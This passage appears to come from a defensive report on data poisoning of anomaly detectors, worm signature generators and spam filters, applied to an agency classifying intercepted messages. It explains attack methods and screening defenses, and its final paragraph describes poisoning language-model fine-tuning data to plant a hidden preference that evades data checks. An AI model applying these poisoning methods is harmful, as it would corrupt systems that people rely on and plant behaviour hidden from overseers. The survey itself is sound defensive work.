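radii. Each item has less effect than the last because it joins a larger pile. To move the center D radii, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) items, a number that grows exponentially with the distance.

A detector that keeps all its past data also adapts slowly to legitimate changes, so operators have good reason to use a window with a fixed number of items, n. In the simplest version that Kloft and Laskov analyze, each new item replaces a hypothetical item equal to the current average. Each attack item then moves the center by 1/n of a radius, and i of them move it by i/n. Removing a randomly chosen item instead has the same effect on average.

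With n = 1,000, an attacker needs about 6,400 items to move the center two radii if the detector keeps all its data, but only 2,000 if it uses the fixed window. Moving the center five radii takes about 147,000 items if the detector keeps everything and 5,000 with the fixed window. Over short distances, keeping all the data gives almost no advantage. A shift of 0.18 radii takes 197 items, compared with 180 for the fixed window. All the exploits in Kloft and Laskov's tests lay within that distance of the edge, so keeping all the data would have done little to stop them.

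Discarding the oldest item, a natural choice for a system that needs recent data, is worse for the defender. The first items discarded are legitimate ones from around the original center, so the attacker gains from both the items added and the items removed. By the same kind of calculation, about 1,160 attack items would then move the center two radii.

Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored item most similar to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations, the center still moved at a steady rate, and with 100 features per item it moved faster than under the simplest rule.

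The formulas also explain why a detector that starts with very few items is easy to move. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied face-recognition systems that add each accepted photograph to the owner's stored samples and never remove any. They set the systems' acceptance thresholds using ten photographs per user. Their simulated attacker wore a series of colored glasses designed to shift the stored samples step by step from the owner's face toward the attacker's. The attack succeeded in more than 70 percent of cases, with fewer than ten attempts to add a photograph, when the attacker knew the neural network, and in about 15 percent when the attacker had to practice on a different one.

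These attack photographs all pushed the stored samples in one direction, so Lovisotto and colleagues checked for that pattern. The check detected more than 99 percent of attacks after two added photographs. It also raised false alarms, because a new beard or different lighting can change a person's photographs in a consistent direction too. When they set the check so that it missed attacks and raised false alarms at the same rate, that rate was between 7 and 14 percent.

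### The limit for a given share

Suppose the attacker sends a fraction ν of the new items and honest users send the rest. The honest items vary, but their average stays at the original center. Let D be the distance, in radii, that the center has moved so far.

With a fixed window, each attack item pushes the center forward by 1/n. Each honest item pulls it back by D/n on average, because the honest items are still centered on the starting point. The expected change per new item is therefore

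[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

At the start D is zero, so nothing pulls the center back. The further the center moves, the harder the honest items pull, until the two effects cancel out at

D = ν / (1 − ν)

The expected movement never exceeds this limit, which is also the number of attack items for each honest one.

| Attacker's share ν | Attack items to honest items | Furthest expected movement, in radii |
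|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 3 to 17 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 9 |

When an attacker controls a small share of the data, the limit on how far they can move the baseline is close to the share itself, but it rises much faster as the share grows. The limit is nine times as high at 90 percent of the data as at 50 percent. At 100 percent there is no limit, because no honest items remain to pull the baseline back.

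The window length n affects how soon the center approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. With a 5 percent attacker share and a window of 1,000 items, the center covers about 61 percent of the distance to the limit after 1,000 new items, honest and attack combined, and 85 percent after 2,000. With a window ten times as long, the attack would take ten times as long.

The limit applies to the center's expected position. The actual center will sometimes move somewhat past it by chance, though less so with a long window. The limit exists only because the detector rejects items far from the center. A plain average has a breakdown point of effectively zero, meaning that an attacker who controls even a tiny share of the data can move it any distance.

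### Tests on web requests and exploits

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to a web server at a German research institute over ten days and drew 2,950 at random as their honest data. Their harmful data consisted of 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether computers are vulnerable. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and set the radius so that the detector would flag one honest request in a thousand.

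In one experiment, the attacker sent all the new data, and each new request replaced the most similar stored one. The detector started with 250 honest requests, and the attacker needed to send between 2 and 35 percent of that number to get an exploit accepted. The center moved only about half as fast as the i/n formula predicts. Requests must be valid byte strings, so the researchers could not place attack requests exactly where they wanted. They approximated those positions by joining pieces of ordinary requests.

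For an attacker with a limited share, they measured how far each exploit lay outside the radius and solved the limit for ν:

ν = D / (1 + D)

The critical share is the smallest share of the data with which the attacker can expect to succeed. It ranged from 5.5 percent for an exploit 0.058 radii outside the edge to 15.2 percent for one 0.179 radii outside. Fifteen of the 20 exploits had critical shares above 13 percent. The paper's text gives a looser range of 5 to 20 percent.

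The researchers then simulated attacks with the most distant and the closest exploits. The most distant one, which targets Microsoft's web server software, failed when the attacker had 14 percent of the data and succeeded with 16 percent, against a predicted threshold of 15.2 percent. The closest one failed at 4.5 percent and succeeded at 6 percent, against a predicted threshold of 5.5 percent.

This is good evidence that the formula is accurate when its assumptions hold, even for real requests with complicated contents. It is much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold on a working network, because all the honest requests were drawn at random from one fixed pool, so their average could not change during an attack.

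Kloft and Laskov suggest that an attacker would find it too expensive to send 5 to 20 percent of the traffic on a highly visible site, but this depends on how much traffic the site gets. Their own server received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker could account for 15.2 percent of its traffic by sending about 2,600 more, or one every 33 seconds. An ordinary computer could do that easily, although the operators might notice.

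### Suspending updates when false alarms rise

The calculation so far assumes that the detector accepts every honest item. But as the center moves toward the exploit, some honest items on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector flags and discards them, which raises the false alarm rate and leaves fewer items to pull the center back. The center can then move further than ν/(1 − ν).

Kloft and Laskov propose using the false alarms as a warning. The operators choose a maximum false alarm rate α. If the detector exceeds it, they stop the updates and return to an earlier version that they consider safe. If the honest items are also spread evenly on both sides of the original center, the expected movement stays below

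[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For a 5 percent share and a maximum false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, this gives 0.058 radii, barely more than the 0.053 from the simpler calculation. If the operators tolerated false alarms on 10 percent of honest items, the limit would be 0.17 radii. The safeguard thus keeps false alarms from adding much to how far the attacker can move the baseline, but an attacker above the critical share may still succeed.

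To choose a maximum false alarm rate, the researchers poisoned the detector with different shares of attack data and recorded the highest rate over 10,000 updates. They chose 0.5 percent, five times the normal rate, because a limit that high would not keep interrupting ordinary operation. But they measured the rate on 500 honest requests at a time, so 0.5 percent is only two or three requests. For real use, they recommend storing new data, for example for 24 hours, and updating the center only when there is enough data to estimate the rate reliably.

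Concept drift can also raise false alarms. *METANOIA* (2025), which presents an intrusion detection system designed to cope with drift, reports that they reach an unacceptable level in some existing detectors. Under Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, drift would stop the updates just when the detector most needed them. An attacker might cause this by sending harmless but unusual traffic, leaving the detector with an outdated baseline.

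### Applying the limit to intercepts

Honest data would also pull against an attacker's data in a centroid computed from phone records, so the risk would grow with the attacker's share. A group that produced 0.001 percent of a collection could move its center by about 0.00001 radii, while the smugglers who produced three quarters of the rare class could move that class's center by up to three radii.

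Secrecy makes the limit safer to rely on, because Kloft and Laskov's attacker knows the center and aims every item perfectly. A less informed attacker, such as a surveillance target, can't expect to move the center any further. Whether the limit is low enough depends on how far outside the radius the harmful items lie. An agency can measure this distance only for examples it already has.

The agency must also know the attacker's share of whatever items the baseline averages. Suppose it builds a baseline from the calls of 400 phones in a port, and smugglers use 20 of them. The smugglers have 5 percent of the phones, but if they make four times as many calls per phone as everyone else, they make 17 percent of the calls, and the limit on how far they can move the baseline rises from 0.05 to 0.21 radii. The agency could prevent this by using the same number of calls from each phone. It could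 not rule out that some of the other 380 phones also belong to smugglers, so the share it calculates is only a minimum.

The share also has to stay constant, because the formula gives each new item the same chance of coming from the attacker. With a window of 1,000 items, 180 attack items in a row would move the center 0.18 radii, enough for any of the 20 exploits. If the detector received 18,000 items over the year, those 180 would be 1 percent of the total. An agency can check for such bursts among senders it already suspects, but for everyone else it can only limit how much any one sender contributes in a given period.

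The hardest assumption to check is that the honest data stays centered on the same point. If the honest average itself moves m radii toward the harmful item, the balance point becomes

D = m + ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5 percent of the data could not get the most distant exploit accepted by poisoning alone, but would succeed if honest traffic also drifted 0.13 radii toward the exploit. Drift in the opposite direction would make the attack harder. The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners treats poisoned data and data drift as separate areas of risk, but their effects add together in a baseline that updates.

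An agency can test whether its traffic as a whole has changed, but many of the usual tests compare data from two periods, and Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that such tests miss certain patterns entirely. In one simulation, the data changed in a cycle that repeated every 100 items. A test comparing each set of 100 items with the next 100 missed the change because both sets always contained one whole cycle. A test comparing the latest 100 items with a fixed set of 150 detected it. Using several tests with different periods reduces the problem.

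Even with a perfect test, the agency could not tell who had moved the average, and it has no trusted reference set that could settle the question. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that a detector's dividing line can also become wrong because the meaning of the data has changed, even when the distribution of the data it observes stays the same.

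Later research has relaxed other parts of the calculation but kept these two assumptions. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compute guaranteed limits on the damage from an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts to it. The paper works out the method for averages and for linear classifiers, which score an item by adding up weighted features. The method still assumes that every new item has the same probability of coming from the attacker and that the honest items come from an unchanging distribution.

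In one version of the averaging problem, attack items must lie within a fixed distance of the true average, rather than of the detector's current center. An agency could apply a similar rule by accepting training items only if they lie within one radius of the original, trusted center. The honest and attack items would then balance at D = ν, where D is the center's displacement in radii and ν is the attacker's share of the data. Even an attacker who supplied all the data could therefore move the center by no more than one radius. However, the detector would also be unable to follow honest traffic that moved outside that region.

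False alarms are easier to check, at least for a large population. When real targets are very rare, nearly every alarm is false, so an agency can estimate the false alarm rate by counting all the alarms, without the usual step of establishing which flagged items were harmless. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) describes timely labels as often impractical or impossible to get for streaming data. Across 55 million phones, an increase in the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent would raise the number of alarms from 55,000 to 275,000.

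The same increase in the false alarm rate, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, would be almost impossible to detect in a baseline of one group's daily calls, because it would mean one false alarm in about 200 days instead of one in about three years. The safeguard is therefore least useful for small groups, whose members can most easily supply a large share of the data.

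## Signature generators trained on traffic the attacker sends

In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems that learned to block internet worms by training on copies of them. A worm is a program that spreads by breaking into one computer after another, and its author writes every genuine example of it. By design, the attacker therefore supplied all the malicious training examples, just as one group supplies all the data in a baseline built from its traffic.

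### How the generators worked

A signature is a pattern that a firewall or intrusion detector uses to recognize harmful traffic. Experts wrote signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm appeared. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) presented a system that generated them automatically. The system looked for computers that tried to connect to many unused addresses, as worms do when searching for victims, and treated whatever those computers sent next as suspicious. It cut the suspicious traffic into blocks and made signatures from the blocks that recurred most, leaving out any on a blacklist drawn from normal traffic.

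A worm can evade such signatures by encrypting each copy differently, so that no long block recurs. In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out that a working copy must still contain certain bytes. They surveyed more than fifteen software vulnerabilities and found that exploits for nearly all of them required some fixed content. One exploit for the Apache web server had to include ordinary strings such as "GET" and "Host:", plus a short value that redirected the server to the attacker's code. Each also appears in harmless traffic, but the combination is distinctive.

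Polygraph learned such combinations by comparing a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of innocuous traffic. A conjunction signature blocks traffic that contains every token, or string of bytes, in a set. A stricter version requires the tokens to appear in a particular order. A Bayes signature scores tokens much as a spam filter does and blocks traffic whose total score exceeds a threshold.

### Red herrings

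A year later, in *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system, Polygraph, using only correctly labeled samples. Their worm carried tokens it did not need. Polygraph's conjunction learner could not distinguish these from the necessary ones, so it put every token that all the samples shared into the signature. The signature then missed any copy of the worm that lacked even one of the unnecessary tokens.

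In the randomized version of the attack, each copy includes each of α extra tokens with probability p. After s samples, about α·p^s of the extra tokens have appeared in every sample and are in the signature. The expected share of new copies that the signature misses is

F = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

With 400 extra tokens and p = 0.995, about 242 are still in the signature after 100 samples, and the signature misses 70 percent of new copies. Newsome and colleagues tested the attack with a real web server exploit that had 800 bytes of padding, enough for 400 two-byte tokens, and the results matched the formula.

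In the dropped version, every copy at first includes all 400 extra tokens. Once Polygraph issues a signature, the worm drops one token, and every new copy gets through until the learner receives one and corrects the signature. The worm then drops another token, and so on up to 400 times. The attacker has to find out when each new signature appears, but waiting too long to drop a token does the attack little harm.

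Newsome and colleagues estimated the damage by modeling a worm that spreads among a million vulnerable computers while the learner monitors 1,000 addresses. The worm infects up to about 1,000 computers for every copy that reaches the learner. Without red herrings, the learner needed five samples, and the worm infected 4,990 computers before an accurate signature stopped it. The dropped version raised this to 330,000 and the randomized version to 305,000. These calculated figures favor the defender because they assume that every new signature reaches all the computers instantly.

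Other learners were less vulnerable. Hamsa, a later system, stops adding tokens once a signature raises few enough false alarms on innocuous traffic. Under the same conditions, it missed 5 percent of new copies, compared with 70 percent for Polygraph's conjunction signature.

### Correlated outliers

Polygraph's Bayes signatures resisted red herrings because the system set their threshold to keep false positives in the innocuous pool below a fixed limit. Extra tokens that never occur in innocuous traffic raise the worm's score but don't change the threshold, so the signature still blocks a worm that stops using them. If the threshold had been the lowest score among the worm samples, the worm could have evaded the signature by dropping those tokens.

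The correlated outlier attack uses tokens that occur in only a small part of innocuous traffic, usually together. Suppose ten tokens always occur together, in 5 percent of legitimate requests, and each copy of the worm includes three of the ten at random. Each token then occurs in 30 percent of the worm samples and 5 percent of the innocuous ones, a ratio of 6. The learner multiplies these ratios as if the tokens were independent, so a legitimate request with all ten tokens scores 6¹⁰, about 60 million. If the worm's necessary tokens contribute a factor of 10,000, a copy of the worm scores 10,000 × 6³, about 2.2 million.

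Any threshold low enough to catch the worm will then also block that 5 percent of legitimate traffic. The error comes from counting ten tokens that always appear together as ten separate pieces of evidence. Collecting more samples does not fix it, because the ratios are already accurate.

Newsome and colleagues supported this attack with calculations and showed that a patient attacker could prepare it before finding a vulnerability to exploit, by planting the chosen tokens in the innocuous pool. Polygraph's designers had proposed using old traffic for that pool so that it would not contain a new worm, but this would not keep out tokens the attacker had planted earlier.

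### Noise injection

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, tested a similar attack on Bayes signatures and combined it with an attack on the other two signature types. Their worm sent a fake with each copy of itself. The fake resembled the copy but lacked the bytes needed to break into a computer. Both had the same sender and destination, so a collection system like Autograph's would put both in the suspicious pool.

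Polygraph's designers expected some harmless traffic in that pool. For its conjunction and ordered signatures, Polygraph grouped similar samples, starting with pairs whose shared content was rarest in innocuous traffic. Perdisci and colleagues therefore gave each copy of the worm random strings that also appeared in its own fake. Polygraph tended to group each copy with its fake instead of with other copies, so the resulting signature described only that pair and didn't catch later copies.

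The fakes also contained overlapping fragments of strings, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", that appear in 5 to 20 percent of legitimate web requests. These fragments were meant to mislead the Bayes signatures. A legitimate request with the whole string contained all the fragments, so the signature counted the same evidence several times.

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate at least 80 percent noise in the suspicious pool. Perdisci and colleagues built their own version of Polygraph, since the original was not public, and tested it with traffic from a university network. With one fake per copy, or 50 percent noise, the attack defeated all three types of signature in 44 percent of 45 trials using one set of strings and in 20 percent of 20 trials using another. With two fakes per copy, the success rates were 62 and 85 percent. A system's tolerance of accidental noise is therefore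 a poor guide to its tolerance of deliberate noise.

Better labeling can stop this attack. Newsome and colleagues suggest running each suspicious request on a closely monitored server to see whether it takes control of the software. This test would exclude the fakes, but not the red herrings or correlated outliers, because those samples are real attacks.

### Allergy attacks

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes a targeted availability attack that made Autograph block legitimate traffic. The attacking computers first behaved like scanners, so that Autograph would treat whatever they sent as suspicious, and then sent pieces of an ordinary request for a web page. Autograph found the same pieces recurring in suspicious traffic and turned them into worm signatures.

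The researchers targeted requests for three pages on a university website, using two attacking computers. To make the attack harder, they put all the blocks from those requests on Autograph's blacklist. But pieces that began or ended at different points produced new blocks that were not on it. When the pieces were at least as long as Autograph's minimum block, at least 80% of attack rounds produced a signature. Many of these signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer. The tests used only recorded attack traffic, so no other suspicious traffic competed with it. Chung and Mok argue that an attacker could overcome such competition by using more computers.

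An attacker can get around a defense that compares each new signature with a sample of normal traffic by targeting a page that does not exist yet, such as a news story whose address will include next week's date. The signature matches nothing in current traffic, so it passes the check. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok describe two advanced attacks that such comparisons cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

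Chung and Mok trace the problem to systems that do not check how a pattern contributes to an attack. They contrast these systems with Vigilante, which replays the attack in isolation and derives its filter from the conditions that let the attack succeed. They consider it not vulnerable to allergy attacks.

### Limits for any pattern learner

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved that these problems extend beyond Polygraph and Autograph. They assume that the true signature consists of n necessary tokens and that the attacker can surround each one with decoys, so the learner has r equally plausible candidates for each token and rⁿ possible signatures. The learner classifies one item at a time, learns the correct label and updates its signature.

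The attacker can force any learner that makes no random choices into at least

n · log₂ r

mistakes. The attacker can keep choosing items on which the remaining possible signatures are evenly split, so that each mistake rules out only half of them. Reducing rⁿ possibilities to one takes n · log₂ r halvings. For a learner that makes random choices, the expected minimum is half as high.

With ten necessary tokens (n) and 1,024 candidates for each (r), the minimum is 100 mistakes. It rises sharply if the defender will not accept one of the two kinds of error. A learner that must never raise a false alarm can be made to miss n(r − 1), or 10,230, attacks. The dropped red herring attack exploits a conjunction learner that avoids false alarms by requiring every token it has not ruled out. The attacker drops the unnecessary ones one by one. A learner that must never miss an attack can be made to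 raise at least rⁿ − 1 false alarms, or about 10³⁰.

These results hold even if every label is correct and the learner can use signatures of any form. They require the attacker to know which features the system uses and to find enough convincing decoys. They also assume, in the defender's favor, that the necessary tokens never change and that the learner gets the correct label after each mistake. Venkataraman and colleagues explain that the learner can eventually find the true signature under these conditions, but may never find it if the attacker can change the necessary tokens.

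The proven minimum number of mistakes is lower when harmful and normal traffic differ clearly. Let d be the fraction of the necessary tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For classifiers that add up weighted features and only need to be right about attacks and regularly occurring normal traffic, the minimum falls to the logarithm of r to the base 1/d. If only five of the ten necessary tokens appear together in normal traffic, d is 0.5 and the minimum is 10 mistakes instead of 100. The proof then no longer rules out a learner that stops at 10 mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will.

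A trusted reference set of normal data can also help. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) considers an attacker who inserts items into a stream of otherwise clean data. It shows that a learner that knows the distribution of the clean data has an advantage over one that doesn't. Even for some very simple classification problems, the number of errors made by a learner without that knowledge must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of items. An intelligence agency without a trusted reference set would be in this weaker position.

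### When the examples are a group's own messages

A classifier trained on the arms smugglers' messages has the same basic weakness as Polygraph. If the smugglers put an unusual greeting in all their shipping instructions, analysts will correctly label the messages relevant, and the classifier will learn the greeting along with the shipping terms. The red herring results are good evidence that correct labels do not prevent this.

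How much the smugglers gain by later dropping the greeting depends on the classifier. Suppose it adds up separate word scores, as Polygraph's Bayes signatures did, and the agency sets the threshold just low enough to catch all its known relevant messages. If the smugglers wrote all of those messages, the greeting raises the threshold, and new messages without it may score too low to be caught. In the earlier example, the smugglers wrote 300 of the 400 messages, and the other 100, which lack the greeting, would keep the threshold low. Setting the threshold by the false alarm rate on harmless traffic would also help the agency. A classifier that fits all its weights together may still be vulnerable, because once the greeting separates the two classes, giving weight to the shipping terms barely reduces the training error. The signature experiments did not test that kind of classifier.

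Because the agency retrains in secret, the dropped version is harder for the smugglers to time. But the agency gets no correction for messages its classifier does not flag, whereas the learner in Venkataraman and colleagues' proofs is corrected after every mistake. The classifier can therefore repeat the same mistake for much longer than the proofs assume.

Genuine shipping instructions still have to tell someone where to be and when, just as a worm has to contain a working exploit. This limits smugglers less than it limits a worm's author, because the vulnerable software determines which bytes an exploit needs, while smugglers can agree on new code words with the people they write to. In the terms of the 2008 proofs, they can change the true signature, so the agency has no assurance that its classifier will ever settle on the right one. Even for worms the constraint has exceptions. In *Feature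 Omission Vulnerabilities*, Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues identified an assumption behind both Polygraph and Hamsa that some vulnerabilities do not meet. Smugglers cannot easily change their underlying activity, such as contacting a ship's crew before it sails. Features based on that activity may be harder to fake than words, but none of the signature studies tested this.

The smugglers could also send fake shipping instructions, as Perdisci and colleagues' worm sent fake copies. A monitored server shows immediately whether an exploit works, but an analyst may have to wait to see whether a shipment arrives. Making fakes would take the smugglers more effort than it takes a worm, because the fakes have to convince analysts without confusing the group's own members. The noise injection tests show what fakes can do to a learner, but not whether a group of people could keep sending enough of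 them.

The allergy attack would apply most directly to an agency that labels messages by sender without reading them. If the agency counts everything from a known smuggler's phone as relevant, much as Autograph treated everything from a scanner as suspicious, the smugglers can get almost any text into the relevant class. They could copy a legitimate shipping firm's routine notices, and the retrained classifier might then send that firm's real messages to analysts. Chung and Mok mention in a footnote that designers of military systems were already seriously concerned about opponents "detraining" their machine-learning systems, but give no details.

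## Screening training data and testing retrained models

A defender who cannot keep an opponent's messages out of the collection can still limit how much each source contributes, screen individual items, adjust the new model's thresholds and test the model before release. Researchers have tried all four on spam filters or network detectors. Most need something an intelligence agency has trouble getting, such as a trusted reference set or a reliable way to tell who sent a message.

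### Limits on each source

Securelist advises against letting a small group of users or internet addresses supply most of the training data. Like a cap on each user's spam reports, this limit works only if the defender can tell one sender from another. An attacker can defeat it with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, each with its own address.

Such a limit does an agency little damage in the harmless class but a great deal in the relevant one. Suppose the 300 relevant messages from the arms smugglers came from 12 phones, and the other 100 relevant messages came from 50 phones with two messages each. A limit of five messages per phone cuts the smugglers' share of the relevant class from 75 to 38 percent, but the agency loses 240 of its 400 examples. If the smugglers had spread the same messages over 60 phones, five to a phone, all 300 would have passed.

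An agency could instead keep all the examples and give each phone's messages a fixed total weight. This has the same weakness, because people who expect surveillance often change phones anyway. The agency may be able to link one person's phones through their locations or contacts, though mistakes would merge unrelated people into one source.

### Rejecting items that do damage

Nelson and colleagues proposed a screening method called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures what each new message does to a small filter. The 2008 version works as follows:

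1. Draw 20 labeled messages at random from the initial training pool and train a filter on them.
2. Train a second filter on the same 20 messages plus the candidate.
3. Use both filters to classify 50 other labeled messages, and count the additional errors that the second filter makes.
4. Repeat with new random draws, five times in all, and average the results.
5. Leave the candidate out of the training set if the average damage exceeds a cut-off.

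The training sets are small on purpose. One message among 21 can visibly change a filter, whereas one among 10,000 usually cannot.

The researchers tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every dictionary email reduced the number of ham (legitimate) messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between the two figures caught all the attack emails and rejected no ordinary spam. But only about 25 of the 50 test messages were ham, so even an ordinary spam message could stop the filter from correctly classifying more than a sixth of them. The researchers also used the same messages to find the gap and to judge the method, and they called the experiment preliminary.

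Nelson ran a larger test for the thesis, with training and test sets of 100 messages each. This version of RONI sets its cut-off by measuring the effect of 50 messages from the existing training set, and rejects any candidate whose effect is more than three standard deviations worse than the median. It again caught every dictionary email, but this time it also rejected about 3 percent of ordinary messages. Under the Usenet attack, screening raised the share of ham that the filter recognized from 47 to 95 percent. With no attack, screening lowered that share from 98 to 95 percent and raised the share of spam recognized from 80 to 87 percent.

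RONI did badly against focused attacks. It caught 7 percent of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's tokens and 25 percent when the attacker knew them all. A focused attack aims to get one future message misclassified, and the test messages seldom share enough of that message's words to show the damage. A defender could add test messages that resemble the mail they most fear losing, such as bids for a contract, but would first have to guess what the attacker would target.

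Nelson mentions two other drawbacks of RONI. It takes a lot of computation, since the thesis version trained six filters for every candidate. It may also slow learning, because a new kind of spam can look harmful when the filter has been trained only on the old kinds.

The second drawback, which is more serious for an agency, is that RONI may favor messages that resemble what the smugglers have already written. The agency's relevant test messages would come from the same 400 examples, and the smugglers wrote three quarters of those. If the smugglers put an unusual greeting in all their shipping instructions, training on another message with that greeting helps the filter recognize the test messages, so RONI accepts it. The first message in a new code may share more words with harmless traffic than with the old instructions, and RONI may reject it.

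RONI also tests items one at a time. A single dictionary email does a lot of damage, but 20 believable messages that each push one or two ordinary words toward the relevant class could all stay below the cut-off.

### Voting among short time slices

In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) screened unlabeled network traffic without a trusted reference set. They assumed that any particular attack is brief. If so, a detector trained on a few hours of traffic will usually not have seen the attack in training and will flag it as abnormal.

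They divided 300 hours of web server traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small anomaly detector, or micro-model, on each. The 100 micro-models then voted on every packet in the next 100 hours. A packet's score was

score = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Lᵢ is 1 if micro-model i finds the packet abnormal and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the model's weight, either the same for all or equal to the number of packets it was trained on. Packets that scored above a threshold V were left for a separate model of abnormal traffic, and the rest trained the final detector.

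Without screening, a detector called Anagram missed every attack in the test data from three servers because it had learned to treat those same attacks as normal traffic. With screening, it caught them all, with a false alarm rate between 0.1 and 0.34 percent. The detection rate of a second detector, Payl, improved less, from 0 to 77 percent on one server and from 64 to 87 percent on another.

The method fails when the attack lasts too long. With equal weights, the vote removes an attack only if the share of micro-models that have learned it is below 1 − V, or 65 percent when V is 0.35. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack into every slice and into the data for the final model, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 percent to between 29 and 38 percent.

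The three servers then shared their models of abnormal traffic, so a server that had learned an attack as normal could remove it if another server had classified it as abnormal. This brought detection back to 100 percent. A quick comparison of the models took less than half a minute but roughly doubled or tripled the false alarm rate, because one site's normal traffic can be unusual at another. Rechecking the training packets against the other sites' models avoided most of those false alarms but took 11 to 33 minutes.

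An agency with several collection sites, or with partner agencies, could make the same exchange. This would help against a group that could send its chaff over only one of the monitored links, but not if the group's traffic looked the same everywhere. The slices also need enough data. Smugglers who make 20 calls a day make two or three in a three-hour slice, which is too few for a baseline. A persistent habit, such as the greeting in every shipping instruction, would appear in nearly every slice that contained any of their messages.

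The vote can also exclude harmless new traffic from training. The 300 hours cover 12.5 days, so if people began using a harmless program halfway through, its traffic would be missing from half the slices. With V at 0.35, the vote could remove that traffic.

### Giving the attack its own model

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a different defense for naive Bayes spam filters. Such a filter has one set of word frequencies for all spam, so attack emails that resemble legitimate email distort the whole set. The defense allows two sets. An algorithm repeatedly estimates which set each email fits better and recalculates the word frequencies. A statistical criterion that penalizes extra complexity determines whether the second set is used. If it is, the defender discards the set whose emails mostly resemble legitimate email.

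The paper separates retraining from first training. At retraining, the defender already has a clean model and knows which messages are new, so the algorithm can start from the old spam frequencies and look for the attack in the new batch. At first training, the attack is mixed in with the genuine spam. Miller and colleagues point out that RONI assumes a clean first model and enough labeled data for testing. When no clean spam model exists, their own method starts the second set from the word frequencies of ham.

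The experiments used about 8,000 ham and 8,000 spam messages for training and added up to 100,000 attack emails. When the attack came at retraining, the ordinary filter's accuracy fell rapidly once there were more than 20,000 attack emails, by which point the attacker had written more than 70 percent of the spam examples. The defended filter's accuracy stayed around 90 percent. When the attack came at first training, the two filters performed about equally against weak attacks, but the defended one did far better against strong ones. These attacks used many more emails than the 101 that disabled SpamBayes, mainly because each email was only as long as ordinary spam.

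An agency that built its first training set from intercepts would face the harder case, because it never had a clean model. It would also have trouble with the last step, because relevant messages that resemble harmless ones may be poison or may equally be real instructions in disguise, which the agency most needs to learn from. The researchers leave two problems for later work: an attacker who poisons both classes at once, and genuine drift during an attack.

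### Attacks designed to pass the screen

Data sanitization means removing unusual-looking items from the data before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to get past five such defenses. Two remove items that are far from the average of their class, but they measure that distance differently. The other three remove, respectively, items that a preliminary model fits badly, items that do not follow the main patterns in the data, and items far from their nearest neighbors.

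In each test, the defender removed the most unusual 5 percent of each class, and the attacker added poisoned items equal to 3 percent of the clean data. With each of the five defenses, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3 to 24 percent, and that of a film review classifier rose from 12 to 29 percent. Older attacks that were not designed to get past the defenses all failed.

The new attacks worked partly because the poison was clustered. A poisoned item far from all honest data still has near neighbors if the attacker puts others beside it, and a model is more likely to fit a group than a single outlier. To evade defenses based on distance from the average, the attacker kept each item just within the permitted distance, much as in the attack on the centroid detector.

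An attacker who controls 3% of the training data can add 21 percentage points of error because training usually minimizes a penalty that grows without limit as a prediction gets worse, which lets a few extreme items outweigh many ordinary ones. If a learner could minimize the number of errors instead, an attacker with a share ν of the data could add at most ν/(1 − ν) to the error rate on the training data, or about 3 points here. However, minimizing the number of errors is computationally very hard in general.

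These results are strong evidence against relying on automatic screening alone, but the attacker had large advantages. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The classifiers were linear, and the poisoned "messages" were lists of word counts that did not have to form sentences, so a human reader might have spotted them. When the defender used a different training method from the one the attacker expected, removing badly fitted items reduced the damage considerably. A surveillance target knows much less than this attacker and has to write messages that make sense.

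Sanitization could still harm an agency without any clever attack. Removing the most unusual 5 percent of its 400 relevant messages would discard 20. The smugglers wrote 300 similar messages, so those 20 would probably come mostly from other groups.

Research on newer models has found the same weakness in screening. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested a filter for the training data of text-summarizing models. The filter caught 90.4 percent of the poisoned items at first, but 73.8 percent when the attacker spread the poison evenly between influential and uninfluential items. A separate test of the trained models still flagged every poisoned one, though under the evenly spread attack their average score was only 8.1, against a threshold of 7.5. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images that worked against 19 attack set-ups, and lists attacks tailored to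 the filter as a remaining limit.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, poisoned the examples used to fine-tune language models so that the models developed a hidden preference. None of 11 data-level defenses reliably stopped the attack, even when the defender knew exactly how it worked. But in the main experiments the attacker poisoned every training example, and the effect weakened as the poisoned share fell. The attack is therefore most relevant where one opponent writes nearly all of the training text. Tests of the finished models sometimes revealed the poisoning, and Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such tests with checks on the data and its origin.

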